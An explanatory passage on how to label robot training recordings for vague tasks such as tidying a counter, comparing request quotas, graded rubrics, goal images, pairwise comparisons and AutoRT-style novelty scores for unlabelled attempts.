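RoboGene's method of choosing the least-used skills first also suggests correcting the narrowing in the invented example by requesting extra proposals for the kinds of task that the strict form rejects most often. If the form accepts 90% of placement tasks and 30% of the others, a laboratory that wants 70 placement tasks and 30 others can request about 78 and 100 proposals respectively, or 178 in total. Generating the extra proposals takes little time compared with running tasks on a robot, but a quota can't help with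 a kind of task that the form always rejects.

### Grades, pictures and comparisons

Another approach is to keep the loose task and ask for something other than a yes or no.

A graded rubric awards points for separate conditions. In the earlier example of 100 attempts at tidying a counter, each attempt could earn one point for each of the three readings it satisfies. The 10 full clearings would get three points each, the 40 attempts that only moved the mugs and the 20 that produced heaps would get one each, and the rest would get none. If training weights each recording by its points, the full clearings supply a third of the total weight.

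A judge who chose a reading at random each time would produce the same average mix. Unlike that judge, the rubric gives the same result when repeated and records which conditions each attempt met, so someone can later decide to train only on the full clearings. People can also apply grades consistently when the grades have written descriptions, as the two engineers who rated the quality of robot attempts did. But somebody still has to choose the conditions and their weights, and people would still disagree about a rubric item such as "looks tidy, 0 to 5", only with more possible scores.

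A goal picture can show what words describe badly, such as how a folded towel should look. Qin and colleagues describe systems, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, that predict how the camera's view will change and choose movements that bring it closer to a goal image. The picture shows where things go, but it also includes many details nobody meant to require, such as the angle of the kettle's handle and the light from the window. "Close enough to the picture" is therefore still vague, as "tidy" was, unless the judge knows which differences matter.

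The picture reflects the owner's standard if the owner photographs the counter when it looks right, but it reflects a model's guess if a model generates it, as in SOAR. A video can also show what should happen along the way, but it adds irrelevant details of speed and route.

Pairwise comparison means judging which of two results is better. This suits words like "neat", since people who disagree about whether a towel is neatly folded may agree about which of two towels is neater. In the counter example, comparison also makes the choice of reading matter less often. There are 3,500 pairs of attempts that ended in different ways. In 2,700 of them, or 77%, one result is at least as good as the other on all three readings and better on at least one. Only the 800 pairs of a mugs-only attempt and a heap depend on the reading. With yes-or-no labels, the label depended on the reading for 60 of the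 100 attempts.

Judges should be able to answer "equally good", as people could when they compared placements for TidyBot, because two results are often equally good under one reading of the task but not under another.

Comparing attempts has two drawbacks for a robot working alone. The attempts should start from similar messes, or one may rank higher only because its counter was easier to clean. And the better of two attempts may still be a failure. A system that imitates its best attempts can use a ranking, but the ranking doesn't show when to stop practising or whether the robot is ready for someone's kitchen. Judging either requires at least one fixed standard, such as a photograph of a result the owner would accept.

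### Recordings without a success label

A system can also let the robot attempt a vague task and leave the success label blank. PlayWorld's video prediction and SOAR's relabelling can both use recordings of these attempts, because neither needs a definition of "tidy".

A system can also sort unlabelled recordings by novelty. AutoRT converts the first and last images of each recording into a vector and compares it with 1,000 clusters of earlier recordings. A recording is rated more novel the further its vector lies from the nearest cluster, whether or not the robot succeeded. In a small trial, the robot announced this score aloud after each attempt, and its supervisor rearranged the room to raise the score. The scenes soon included overturned recycling bins and objects piled on chairs.

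The score depends only on the first and last images, so a minute of careful wiping on an already clean table would score as if nothing had happened. It can also reward a robot for making a pointless mess. But a laboratory can use it to look for variety without asking a judge to grade "creative" tasks.

If a task had no success criterion, the success label on its recording has to stay blank. If the training software treats a blank label as a failure, every exploratory recording becomes a bad example of its task. If the software treats it as a success, the robot learns to imitate whatever it happened to do. The recording should keep its original instruction, the images and a note that nobody set a criterion. Someone can then write a criterion later and label the recording, if the cameras captured enough to check it.
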